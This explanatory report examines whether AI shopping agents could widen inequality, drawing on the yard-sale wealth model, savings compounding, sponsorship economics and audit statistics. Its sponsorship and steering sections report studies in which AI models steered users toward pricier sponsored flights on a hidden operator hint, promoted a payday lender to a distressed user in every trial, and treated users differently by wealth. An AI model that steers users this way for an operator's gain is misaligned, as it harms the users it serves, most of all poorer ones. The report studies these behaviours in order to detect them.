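Small tilts can compound, but probably not as dramatically as the best-known mathematical model of trade and inequality suggests. In this "yard-sale" model, fair trades eventually leave one person with everything, and a modest advantage for the rich can concentrate wealth despite steady redistribution. The model shows which way a tilt pushes wealth and why there may be a threshold for concentration. It can't forecast the effect of AI agents, because it leaves out wages and production and its trades have much larger stakes than a grocery bill. Tilts can also compound in a more ordinary way, by reducing savings. If a household loses $220 a year that it would otherwise have saved, it could be about $14,600 poorer after 30 years.

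### A fair coin and one winner

In the yard-sale model, a fixed group of people shares a fixed amount of wealth. In each round, two random people trade. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that one of them makes a mistake, such as paying too much, so some wealth changes hands. The amount is a fraction *f* of the poorer person's wealth, since few people risk everything they own on a single deal. Each person is equally likely to gain.

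Suppose *f* is 0.2 and someone with $1,000 trades twice with much richer people. A win multiplies the poorer person's wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one win and one loss leave them with $1,000 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $960.

| Result of two trades | Probability | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 25% | $1,440 |
| One win and one loss, in either order | 50% | $960 |
| Two losses | 25% | $640 |

The average is still $1,000, so the coin is fair, but three times out of four the person ends up with less than they started with. After 50 wins and 50 losses, they would have $130. The richer traders make the same bets at much lower risk, because a $200 stake is a fifth of the poorer person's wealth but only 0.02% of a millionaire's. The millionaire can therefore survive a long run of losses.

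Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof that one person always ends up with everything. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of each person's share of total wealth. If two people each own half, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If one then wins a tenth of the total from the other, it becomes 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. When the two start with unequal shares, the sum can fall after a single trade, but on average every trade raises it by at least twice the square of the stake. The sum can never exceed 1, so the stakes must eventually shrink to nothing, which happens only when everyone but one person has nothing left to bet. With a fair coin, each person's chance of ending up with everything equals their initial share of the wealth.

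### Favouring the poor may not be enough

Biasing the coin towards the poorer person doesn't necessarily prevent this outcome. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, give the probability of winning that the poorer person needs:

*p*\* = ln(1 − *f*) / [ln(1 − *f*) − ln(1 + *f*)]

When *f* is 0.2, *p*\* is about 0.55. If the poorer person wins 52% of the time, they gain an average of 0.8% of their wealth per trade, yet their typical wealth falls by about 1.2% per trade. A few very lucky people pull up the average while most lose. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (Moukarzel, 2011) shows that this can happen with any pattern of wins and losses, not only coin flips.

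The required bias is much smaller when the stakes are small. If *f* is 0.01, the poorer person needs to win only 50.25% of the time.

A fixed bias towards the richer person, with no redistribution, always leads to one person owning everything. Börgers and Greengard's proof covers this case too.

### When the advantage grows with wealth

Boghosian and colleagues add two opposing forces to the model. The first, wealth-attained advantage, biases the coin towards the richer person, and the bias grows with the gap in wealth. It represents privileges such as lower interest rates on loans and higher returns on investments. Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, motivate it with James Baldwin's remark about "how extremely expensive it is to be poor". The second, redistribution, takes the same small fraction of everyone's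 wealth and divides the proceeds equally.

If someone with wealth *w* trades with someone with wealth *x*, the first person's wealth changes by

Δ*w* = *f* × min(*w*, *x*) × η + τ × *f*² × (μ − *w*)

Here min(*w*, *x*) is the smaller of the two fortunes, μ is average wealth and τ is the strength of redistribution. The coin, η, is +1 if the first person wins and −1 if they lose. Its average value is

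E[η] = ζ × *f* × (*w* − *x*)/μ

where ζ is the strength of the wealth-attained advantage. These equations measure time in units that let the number of trades drop out.

Suppose average wealth is $100,000, *f* is 1%, τ is 0.036 and ζ is 0.05. When someone with $100 million trades with someone of average wealth, the stake is $1,000. The richer person wins about 75% of the time and gains an average of $500 per trade. Redistribution costs them about $360, so their fortune grows. If τ were 0.06, redistribution would cost them $600 and their fortune would shrink. The threshold is where τ equals ζ.

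Above the threshold, the richest don't take everything, because the people they trade with have less and less to lose. Once everyone else's average wealth has fallen to $72,000, the stake is $720 and the average gain is $360, which redistribution cancels. In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016) express this as an equation for *c*, the share of all wealth held at the very top:

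rate of change of *c* = *c* × [ζ × (1 − *c*) − τ]

The term ζ × (1 − *c*) is what the top gains from everyone else, and τ is what it loses to redistribution. They balance when

*c* = 1 − τ/ζ

With these numbers, *c* is 1 − 0.036/0.05 = 28%. In a very large population, a vanishingly small fraction of people hold this share. Near the threshold, a small change in the advantage changes the share substantially. It would be 10% if ζ were 0.04, and zero if ζ were 0.036 or less.

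The process is slow when the stakes are small. Each person would have to make about 2.4 million trades for the top share to grow from 1% to 14%, halfway to its limit. At 1,000 trades a year, that would take more than 2,000 years.

According to Boghosian and colleagues, an earlier version of the model with a fixed bias switched abruptly from shared wealth to one person owning everything. In their version, the top share rises gradually from zero, and they attribute the difference to how the bias depends on the wealth gap.

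An AI agent's advantage probably wouldn't keep growing with its user's wealth. Someone with $100 million can't buy a much better shopping agent than someone with $5 million. Suppose the best agent wins an average of 10% of the stake, or $100 in the example above, for anyone who can afford it. Redistribution would cancel that gain once a fortune reached about $28 million, so nobody in a large country would accumulate a noticeable share of all wealth. Firms may be an exception, because a large retailer makes millions of sales in the time a person makes a few purchases. Its owners' total gains can keep growing even if the advantage per sale stays the same.

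### How closely does the model resemble shopping?

The main difference between the model and shopping is the size of the stakes. A household with $10,000 might make 1,000 purchases of $30 a year and typically pay $3 too much or too little, so each stake would be 0.03% of its wealth. If overpaying and underpaying were equally likely, its typical wealth would take 22 million purchases, or 22,000 years, to fall by about two thirds. Luck in everyday shopping therefore concentrates wealth too slowly to matter.

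If a consistent tilt also makes the household lose an average of 1%, or $0.30, on each purchase, the same fall in wealth takes only 33 years. At these stakes, the tilt has nearly 700 times as much effect as luck does in the fair version of the model. A tilt of a twentieth of a cent per purchase in the household's favour would cancel the effect of luck.

Even the 33-year estimate depends on the household paying for everything out of its existing wealth. Real households earn wages, and most would cover a loss of $300 a year by spending or saving a little less. The yard-sale model also leaves out gains from trade. The sale of the second-hand desk left both the buyer and the seller better off, but in the model one person's gain is always the other's loss, so everyone except the eventual winner would have been better off never trading.

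The people who build these models acknowledge much of this. Boghosian and colleagues write that the model needs production and consumption before anyone uses it to study policy. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, discuss the limits of such models' assumptions and argue for representing the economy's structure more explicitly. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) reports economists' objection that physics-style models conserve whatever people exchange, whereas an economy doesn't conserve money.

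The result also depends on the rule for setting stakes. Wagner notes in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) that researchers have chosen these rules "somewhat arbitrarily" and that different rules produce very different levels of inequality. If everyone bets the same fixed sum on a fair coin, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.5 instead of rising to 1. A grocery bill is arguably closer to a fixed sum than to a share of the poorer party's wealth.

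Adding economic growth doesn't necessarily prevent concentration. Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026), in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, simulated 1,000 people whose wealth grew at random between trades. Growth helped the poorest only if the trades strongly favoured the poorer party. *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (2021) describes a version in which wealth concentrates if growth goes to people in proportion to what they already own, but not if it is shared more equally.

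Who trades with whom also affects how concentrated wealth becomes. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel found that when people trade only with their neighbours, wealth collects in the hands of many locally rich people instead of one person. The more connections people have, the fewer of these rich people there are. AI agents that can search every seller would add connections, which might let a few sellers replace many local ones. This is conjecture, since the model doesn't cover whether those sellers would also charge less.

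### Does the model fit real wealth data?

Supporters of the model argue that it fits real data too well to dismiss. *The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) extends it to allow for debt and compares it with ten US household surveys from 1989 to 2016, supplemented by the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. With three adjustable numbers, the model matches the distribution of wealth with an average error of less than 0.16%. Every survey falls above the threshold, with 22% to 32% of wealth condensed at the top. For 2016, the fitted values are the 0.036 and 0.05 used above, and allowing for debt raises the condensed share from 28% to 29.7%. Polk and Boghosian fitted the same model to 14 European countries and found all of them near the threshold.

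The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence that trading works this way. Li and colleagues estimated redistribution and advantage from the wealth distribution itself, not from taxes or transactions. They acknowledge that the two are partly redundant, because more advantage has much the same effect as less redistribution.

The estimated share at the top is also unstable. For 2013, it was 8% in the version without debt and about 30% in the version with debt. The higher figure is hard to take literally. Greenberg and Gao cite an estimate that the richest 1% of Americans held 35.5% of household wealth that year. If a vanishingly small group had held 30%, the rest of the top 1%, more than a million households, would have shared less than 6%.

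Another problem is that Li and colleagues assume the wealth distribution adjusts quickly compared with changes in the economy. Yet their estimate of redistribution fell by more than half in 27 years, and with 1% stakes and 1,000 trades a year, the model's wealth distribution takes centuries to adjust. It could adjust fast enough only if people regularly staked a large part of their wealth, as they may with some investments but not with shopping.

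Transaction records would provide a more direct test. Wagner estimated from millions of transactions in the cryptocurrency Ethereum that its trading pattern would lead to a highly unequal distribution of wealth. However, many people use cryptocurrency to speculate, so this is weak evidence about household purchases.

### Compounding through saving

Tilts can also compound through ordinary saving, with no need for a special model. Suppose agents handle $22,000 of a household's spending each year, and a 1% tilt costs it $220. If the household would otherwise have saved that money at an annual return of *r*, its loss after *n* years is

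$220 × [(1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1]/*r*

A household that overpays by $220 a year for 30 years would end up about $14,600 poorer if it could have invested that money at a 5% annual return. Of that, $6,600 is the overpayment itself and $8,000 is missed investment returns. At a 2% return, the total would be about $8,900.

Poorer households spend most of what they earn, so a tilt would mainly reduce what they can buy. The effect on wealth therefore depends on who would have saved the money. In the earlier one-year example of a 1% tilt towards firms, a household in the bottom half lost $210 and one in the top tenth gained $2,330. Suppose the poorer household would have saved a tenth of its loss and the richer one saves half of its gain. Both earn 5% a year on their savings, and the tilt lasts 30 years. The starting wealth and the savings rates are invented.

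| | Bottom half | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | $10,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Wealth after 30 years without the tilt | $43,200 | $12,966,000 |
| Change due to the tilt | −$1,400 | +$77,400 |

Without the tilt, the richer household starts and ends with 300 times as much as the poorer one, because their savings grow at the same rate. With the tilt, it ends up with 312 times as much. If the poorer household would have saved the whole $210 each year, it loses $14,000 instead of $1,400, and the ratio rises to about 446. The same tilt can therefore widen the wealth gap a little or a lot, depending on whether it reduces a poor household's spending or its saving.

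Debt can make the loss grow faster. If a household puts the extra $220 a year on a credit card that charges 20%, it owes about $1,640 after five years. The same amounts saved at 5% would have grown to about $1,220.

Compounding through saving has no threshold, and it doesn't make the tilt itself any larger.

### Could gains buy better agents?

A tilt could grow if people with good agents got better deals and spent part of the savings on even better agents. This is a hypothesis. Stronger agents usually beat weaker ones from the same company, but there is no direct evidence that people spend their gains on upgrades.

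The closest formal parallel is *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (2026), which models people whose bargaining power depends on their wealth. In one version, the transfer is proportional to the difference between the square roots of the two people's wealth. With a proportionality constant of 1, someone with 100 units takes 10 − 5 = 5 units from someone with 25. If the two meet again, they have 105 and 20, and the transfer rises to about 5.8. People meet at random, but the richer person always gains, and anyone who reaches zero stays there. The model covers bargaining power in general and does not include AI agents.

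Whether the loop would keep growing depends on how much each upgrade adds to savings. Suppose a better agent saves a household $220 in the first year. The household spends a fifth of each year's savings on upgrades, and each dollar spent adds $2 to the following year's savings. The savings rise to $308 in the second year and level off at about $367. They would grow indefinitely only if each dollar kept adding more than $5. That can't last in shopping, because an agent can never save its user more than the surplus on what they buy.

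Investment has no such ceiling, because the gain grows with the amount invested. If an agent could raise returns by half a percentage point, a household with $3 million invested would earn an extra $15,000 in the first year, while one with $10,000 would earn an extra $50. At $240 a year, only the richer household would buy the agent. If returns otherwise averaged 5%, the richer household's wealth would grow from 300 to about 345 times the poorer one's in 30 years. This is much closer to an advantage attained through wealth than cheaper groceries are.

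If the agent instead charged 0.25% of the amount invested, as the robo-adviser Wealthfront did on larger accounts, the poorer household would pay $25 for its extra $50 and the richer one $7,500 for its extra $15,000. Both would keep the same percentage gain, so the richer household would still be 300 times as wealthy.

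## Would competition remove the tilts?

Competition should remove tilts that shoppers can see, such as a higher price for an identical product, but hidden tilts could last. Users won't leave an agent over a 1% loss they never notice, and a neutral agent may cost them more than the tilt does. Sellers will also adapt. If agents routinely win discounts, sellers can raise list prices, and people who shop without agents may pay more.

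### The case for optimism

Buyers have to find out what sellers charge, compare terms, haggle and check that the seller delivers. Economists count this work as a transaction cost, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could reduce such costs dramatically. The people who gain most could be those who now skip the work because they lack the time or skill. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who make such deals all the time, and an agent could give that buyer the experience of a frequent trader. Agents would also take on jobs that people don't bother with today, such as getting ten quotes to fix a sink.

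Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage. An agent that read their old bills could pick a cheaper one, and firms would then earn less from confusing contracts.

Some evidence supports this optimism. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that agents searched more extensively than human shoppers. Agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but this effect was weaker than in people. Agents can also respond far more strongly to price. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a price difference changed people's choices by 9.4 percentage points and those of Llama 4 Maverick, one of 17 models tested, by 93.2. If most shoppers used such an agent,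 a seller that undercut its rivals would gain many more customers.

Agents that belong to their users could also weaken platforms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* points out that such an agent can carry its user's preferences from one service to another, manage subscriptions and challenge unfair charges. It could also find other users with the same complaint and help them leave together. A marketplace that ranks its own products first, as Amazon appears to have done, has less power over shoppers whose agents also look elsewhere.

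But many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, and it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons. Sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare. And when products differ, easier search helps people find the one that suits them best, which can let its seller charge more.

### Would users notice, and could they leave?

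Competition can remove a tilt only if users notice that their agent is doing badly, can leave it, and can find another whose operator gains from serving them well.

A 1% tilt on a $50 pair of shoes is 50 cents. The buyer sees one price and never learns what a better agent would have paid, and people in Project Deal rated the weaker agent's deals as fair as the stronger one's. The operator may not notice either. According to *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel agents, platforms usually test a change by checking whether more travellers book. A message that persuades someone to book an unsuitable hotel with a higher commission scores as well on that test as one that helps them find a better hotel. An operator that keeps whatever raises bookings could therefore unintentionally end up with a biased agent.

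Switching agents may also be hard. An agent that has learned its user's tastes over several years is more useful than a new one, at least at first. Users may have to choose between an agent that works for them but has poor access to a platform's data and one with better access that works for the platform.

Some platforms block outside agents, and American law gives them considerable power to do so. In 2000, a court stopped a company from collecting eBay's auction listings for comparison, even though the company's software generated only about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. In Amazon's more recent case against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform (*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes both cases). Under such a rule, a shop could shut out the agents that are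 best at finding lower prices elsewhere.

Switching to another agent, however easy, doesn't remove the tilt if the new agent has it too. In the steering experiment, models from different companies steered the same users in much the same direction.

### Who pays for the agent?

Human agents often take a percentage of the deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be much cheaper because software costs almost nothing to copy. They think many could be free to use, funded by advertising or sales of other products.

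OpenAI already sells advertising in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several messages, and that the system then runs an auction and shows a sponsored placement. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", which talk on a business's behalf to users who click on its ad. Amazon's advertisers can also buy ads in ChatGPT, according to *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026).

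Sales fees are at an earlier stage. Meta is counting on them to pay for Muse, whereas OpenAI currently takes no cut of purchases through its Wallet. Owen (2026) notes in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* that these purchases could eventually become a new source of income.

Subscriptions tie the operator's income more closely to the user's satisfaction, but they don't guarantee good service for everyone. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyzes a platform that sells an ad-free plan alongside cheaper plans with ads. The platform has a reason to improve the cheaper plans, because a more capable AI model can match ads to users better, but also a reason to weaken them, because subscribers will pay more for the ad-free plan if the alternatives are worse. In the paper's model, the platform can weaken its middle plans and charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it.

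Even a fully informed user might keep a biased agent, because paying a fixed fee for a neutral one saves money only for people who spend enough. If a neutral agent costs $240 a year, a household that spends $10,000 a year through a free one should switch only if the tilt exceeds 2.4%. For a household that spends $40,000, the threshold is 0.6%. Competition from a paid agent would therefore leave poorer households exposed to much larger tilts than big spenders. If the neutral agent's price fell to $50, the thresholds would fall to 0.5% and about 0.1%, so cheaper AI would protect both households much better.

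### What sponsorship does to recommendations

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how AI models behave when an operator's interests conflict with the user's. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that 15 of the 23 models favoured a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The models had received a mild hint about sponsorship in their system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which users normally can't see.

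*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these figures fell to 1.0% and zero. So the models could compare the flights fairly but often didn't unless the user asked. Asking is free, but people who don't know they need to ask are unlikely to benefit.

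Maier and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o advise a user in financial distress, and both promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, a result that is worse for poor users than for rich ones. These models are old, and newer ones may well refuse.

These experiments show what an operator could do. They aren't evidence that OpenAI or any other company gives its agents such instructions, and ChatGPT's ads are separate placements that users can choose to click. An agent may resist advertising from someone else. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents penalised products tagged "sponsored" but favoured products that the platform endorsed. An agent can apparently resist a shop's ads and still follow its own operator's hints, so it matters who runs the agent.

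### Accurate advice can leave shoppers worse off

Even if the operator is honest and the agent ranks products perfectly, some shoppers can lose, because sellers change their prices and people don't always choose the best option on a shortlist. Guo and colleagues show this in a model of a platform that hosts two of three products and whose AI can also find the third.

The products differ in quality. When people compare two of them, they give too much weight to whichever differs more in percentage terms, price or quality. In the cases below that is price, so the value a shopper perceives is

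δ × θ × *q* − *p*

Here *q* is quality, *p* is the price and θ is how much the shopper would pay for each unit of quality. δ is the fraction of that value the shopper takes into account. The real benefit is θ × *q* − *p*.

Take a shopper with a δ of 0.7 who wants a coffee machine. The numbers are invented.

| Machine | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $100 | $50 | $46 |
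| Middle | $70 | not on the platform | $22 |
| Basic | $40 | $15 | $12 |

Without AI, the shopper compares the best machine (0.7 × 100 − 50 = 20) with the basic one (0.7 × 40 − 15 = 13), buys the best and gains $50. An AI assistant then correctly shortlists the best and middle machines, which would actually gain them $54 and $48. But the shopper now values the best machine at 24 and the middle one at 27, so they buy the middle one and are $2 worse off than without AI. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox, because the shopper loses out even though the best machine is on the shortlist and costs less than before.

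An agent that picks the product itself would avoid this mistake, but sellers may then charge more. Suppose the three products have qualities of 100, 80 and 20, the platform hosts the top two, and shoppers' values of θ are spread evenly from $0 to $10. With δ still at 0.7, the model's formulas give these prices:

| Product | Price without AI | Price with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $87.50 | $123.53 |
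| Middle | $35.00 | $47.06 |
| Basic | not on the platform | $5.88 |

People had kept both prices down by giving price too much weight. The agent gives quality its full weight, so fewer customers leave when the better products cost more. The average shopper's gain falls from about $419 to $393, and everyone who was already buying is worse off. Only about 3% of shoppers gain. They used to buy nothing and now buy the basic product, and they are among the poorest if willingness to pay reflects income.

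This outcome depends on the assumed bias. If people already gave quality its full weight (δ = 1), the agent would lower the price of the best product from $125 to $123.53 and that of the middle one from $50 to $47.06. In other versions of the model, total consumer surplus rises. For example, when the platform hosts the best and worst products and the AI only recommends, consumers gain as a group and both hosted prices always fall. The model shows that accurate advice doesn't guarantee a benefit, but not how often shoppers would lose.

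### Sellers can make prices hard to check

Agents can miss a good deal if they have to pay to check the details. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that Wadi and Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffee products. The agents had to request each piece of information separately, including the package's weight. In some sessions, each request had a simulated cost of $10.

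| Instruction | Chose lowest unit price, free checks | Chose lowest unit price, $10 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the instruction was vague and checks were costly, the models often didn't ask for the weight. An agent that skips this check might choose a 250-gram bag for $7 over a 500-gram bag for $12 and pay 17% more per gram.

A person might also reasonably skip checking the weight of a bag of coffee if the check cost ten dollars. Real checks cost a tiny fraction of that, so the drop from 89% to 29% probably exaggerates the problem. Still, an operator that pays for the computing behind a free agent saves money if the agent checks less. Users who know to ask for the lowest unit price would lose less than those who don't.

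Ning's simulated subscription market shows why sellers might make checking harder. When the AI buyer had a calculator, a seller that added a monthly markup of 4 earned an average profit of 17.7 if it described its fees plainly and 28.2 if it put the same terms in a different order. Dropping the markup while keeping the reordered description reduced its profit to 20.4. When the buyer received verified total prices, a seller with a plain description earned more by dropping the markup (34.2) than by keeping it (31.9). The rival's offer was the same in each case. Dropping the markup raised profit only when the buyer had verified totals, so providing those totals did more for price competition than providing a calculator.

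Sellers can also target what agents respond to. Allouah and colleagues found that a seller could gain market share by making small changes to its product descriptions. *A Cue's Hidden Price* treats such cues as hidden discounts because, like a lower price, they make an agent more likely to choose a product. If a phrase is worth 3% to the agents in a market, a seller can add it, raise the price by 3% and lose no sales to them.

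### What happens to people without agents?

Suppose a shop sells a table for $100 and finds that AI agents always negotiate 5% off. To keep its average revenue at $100 per table, it has to raise the list price, by an amount that depends on how many customers have agents:

| Customers with agents | Price without an agent | Price with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100.50 | $95.48 |
| 50% | $102.56 | $97.44 |
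| 90% | $104.71 | $99.48 |
| 100% | – | $100.00 |

The first people to get agents save nearly 5%, and everyone else is barely affected. Once 90% have agents, users save only about 50 cents compared with the original price, but the remaining 10% pay $4.71 more. People then need an agent just to avoid the higher price. If those without agents are mostly poor or old, the effect is regressive, even though no agent has treated anyone unfairly.

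This example assumes that people without agents keep buying from the shop after it raises its list price. If a rival still charges everyone $100 and these buyers notice, the increase fails.

Agents can also protect people who don't use them. Suppose another shop pays $80 for each toaster and has to charge all 100 of its customers the same price. Customers with agents won't pay more than the $100 that rivals charge, while the others don't compare prices and would pay $110. If 20 customers have agents, the shop makes a profit of $2,400 by charging $110 and losing those 20, but only $2,000 by charging $100 and keeping everyone. If 40 have agents, the profit from charging $110 falls to $1,800, so the shop cuts its price to $100 and the 60 customers without agents save $10 each.

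Agents in the first shop haggle for individual discounts, whereas those in the second only compare posted prices. Agents that compare prices should therefore help other shoppers, while agents that bargain may hurt them. But the benefit disappears if a shop can tell which customers have agents, because it can then charge those customers $100 and everyone else $110. Ning mentions this possibility but doesn't simulate it, and no study has measured either effect in a real market.

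Many people probably won't have such agents for some time. Most consumers in a Bain & Company survey cited by the University at Buffalo (2026) wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase on its own.

### Which tilts would last?

Competition should work best where products are identical and the total price is easy to verify. If one agent pays $510 for a television that another finds for $500, a user, journalist or rival company can spot the difference. Competition should also soon stop agents from choosing obviously unsuitable phone contracts or accepting deals that lose money, since a rival can easily show that its own agent does better.

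Commissions are likely to last longer when products differ, because a user whose agent books a $220 hotel can't easily tell whether a $200 one would have suited them just as well. Competition could even make this tilt worse. An operator that earns more from sellers can afford to offer a better free agent or cash back, and users notice those benefits but don't see the tilt that pays for them. Schwab's robo-adviser similarly attracted customers with a zero advisory fee.

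People with strong agents could also keep getting better deals than people with weak ones, unless competition makes the best agents available to everyone or shops go back to fixed prices.

Wealth-based steering may be the hardest tilt for competition to remove, because users might like the results. A rich user who gets a comfortable direct flight has no reason to complain, even if they would have been just as happy with a cheaper one. A poor user whose agent never mentions a university with full scholarships doesn't know they missed it. An operator that judges its agent by customer satisfaction would find nothing to fix in either case.

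## How could a small tilt be detected?

A tilt too small to notice in one deal can show up across many deals. Detecting a 1% price gap between two groups takes about 6,300 ordinary deals from each group, or about 200 pairs of matched requests. Getting the right data is harder than doing the statistics. Matched requests show how an agent treats invented users, but the companies that run the agents own most of the records of what real users pay.

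### How many deals does it take?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent's richer users pay 1% more than its poorer users. Prices also vary for other reasons. Even after the auditor adjusts for the type of product, they have a standard deviation of 20%, so a typical deal is about 20% above or below the average. The auditor then needs this many deals in each group:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × σ²/δ²

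Here σ is the standard deviation (20%) and δ is the gap the auditor is looking for (1%). Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests where no gap exists, the usual significance level. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 means the test finds a real 1% gap four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% power. The answer is about 6,300.

An auditor who can send the same request from two profiles that differ only in wealth needs far fewer. Both profiles want the same flight on the same day, so most of the other variation disappears. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation (σ_d) of only 5%, the number of pairs is

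*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × σ_d²/δ²

| Gap | Ordinary deals per group | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,300 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 630,000 | 20,000 |

Both formulas assume that deals are independent, which is often wrong because one household's purchases have a lot in common. If each household makes 100 purchases and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor needs about six times as many deals, or 37,000 from about 370 households in each group. Likewise, an auditor who sends one pair of profiles 200 times learns only how the agent treats those two profiles, not rich and poor people in general.

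### Where could the evidence come from?

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-profile audit before release | Whether the agent responds to a user's wealth | Real users, sellers and prices |
| Test accounts on a live service | What the public version does | Users unlike the test accounts |
| Simulated market with many agents | How sellers adapt, and what happens to people without agents | Whether real sellers and shoppers behave the same way |
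| Transaction logs | What people paid, including very small gaps | Why they paid it, and anything the operator didn't record |
| Data donated by users | Real deals, without the operator's cooperation | People who don't volunteer |

Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, which found wealth-based steering, is the best example of a matched-profile audit. Each simulated user gave a reason for the request, such as a meeting in Chicago, and the researchers checked that these reasons explained only 0.1% to 0.2% of the variation in recommended prices. They then used a sign-flip test. If wealth made no difference, the richer user in each pair would be as likely to see cheaper options as more expensive ones. With 16 pairs, the chance of all the price differences going in the same direction would be 1 in 32,768.

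The study had fewer trials for its baseline agents, which had no personal data. They completed only 182 to 214 trials for each type of purchase, which is one reason the researchers couldn't tell whether a $14 fall in insurance prices for poor users was real.

An audit can also measure a tilt towards a seller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes a method in which an agent chooses between two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one carries a cue that might sway the agent. The auditor then changes the price difference until the cue no longer gives that product an advantage. If that happens when the product costs 3% more, the cue is worth 3% of the price. The auditor also swaps the products' positions, in case the agent favours whichever comes first.

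The method uses 24 trials for each pair of products at each price, so a measured choice rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Finding a 1% tilt would therefore take many pairs. An agent may also treat a higher price as a sign of quality, which this method can't rule out.

### Does the public get the same agent?

Auditors usually reach a model through its API, the connection software developers use, because it lets them choose the model and its settings. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API gives the same results as the consumer version. They sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, and sent every question to the matching API a fraction of a second later.

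The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of websites that both answers displayed as sources by the number that either displayed. If two answers cite ten websites each and share two, the overlap is 2/18, or 11%. The average overlap between the app and the API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of the difference may be random, since the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They also couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT app and API used the same model, because the app doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering.

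Although this study measured sources rather than prices, it gives good reason to doubt that a gap measured through an API, as in the steering experiment, is the same size in the app. The design also can't detect personalisation, because every session was logged out and had no history. To detect it, auditors need accounts with existing history.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on the social network X in November 2024. A language model played 14 invented people, with 80 accounts each, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. All the accounts for one person had the same instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. The effect of the displayed attribute is

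Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

Here *Y* is the outcome, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two versions of the attribute, and π is the user's behavior, which stays the same. On a shopping service, *Y* would be the price. If richer test users also browsed more expensive products, an auditor couldn't tell whether the service had responded to their wealth or to their browsing.

Changing an attribute had little effect on what X showed, averaged over all 14 people. But for individual people, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, in different directions. An agent might similarly cost older rich users more and older poor users less, and an audit that compared only old and young users would show no difference.

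Live tests with real people are more convincing but waste a lot of effort. Groundwork Collaborative could use data from fewer than half of the volunteers in its Instacart test. Some had trouble with the app, missed an item in their screenshots or chose the wrong size of cereal box. If the remaining 193 were split evenly between richer and poorer shoppers, and their basket totals had a standard deviation of 2.5%, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 1% or more between the two groups' average totals.

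At one shop, all the volunteers saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The discount therefore looked larger to some shoppers than to others, which a comparison of final prices would miss.

### Simulated markets as test beds

Researchers can use a simulated market to study what happens when sellers respond to millions of agents, which testing one agent can't show. They can run the same week of trading twice, with and without a tilt, and see who ends up with the money, a cleaner comparison than any real market allows. They can also raise the share of shoppers with agents from 10% to 90% and record what shoppers without agents pay.

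Ning's subscription market is a small example. Sellers tailored their offers to each AI buyer, which a test with fixed offers would have missed. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) also uses a simulated market to study how sellers adapt and what happens to people without assistants.

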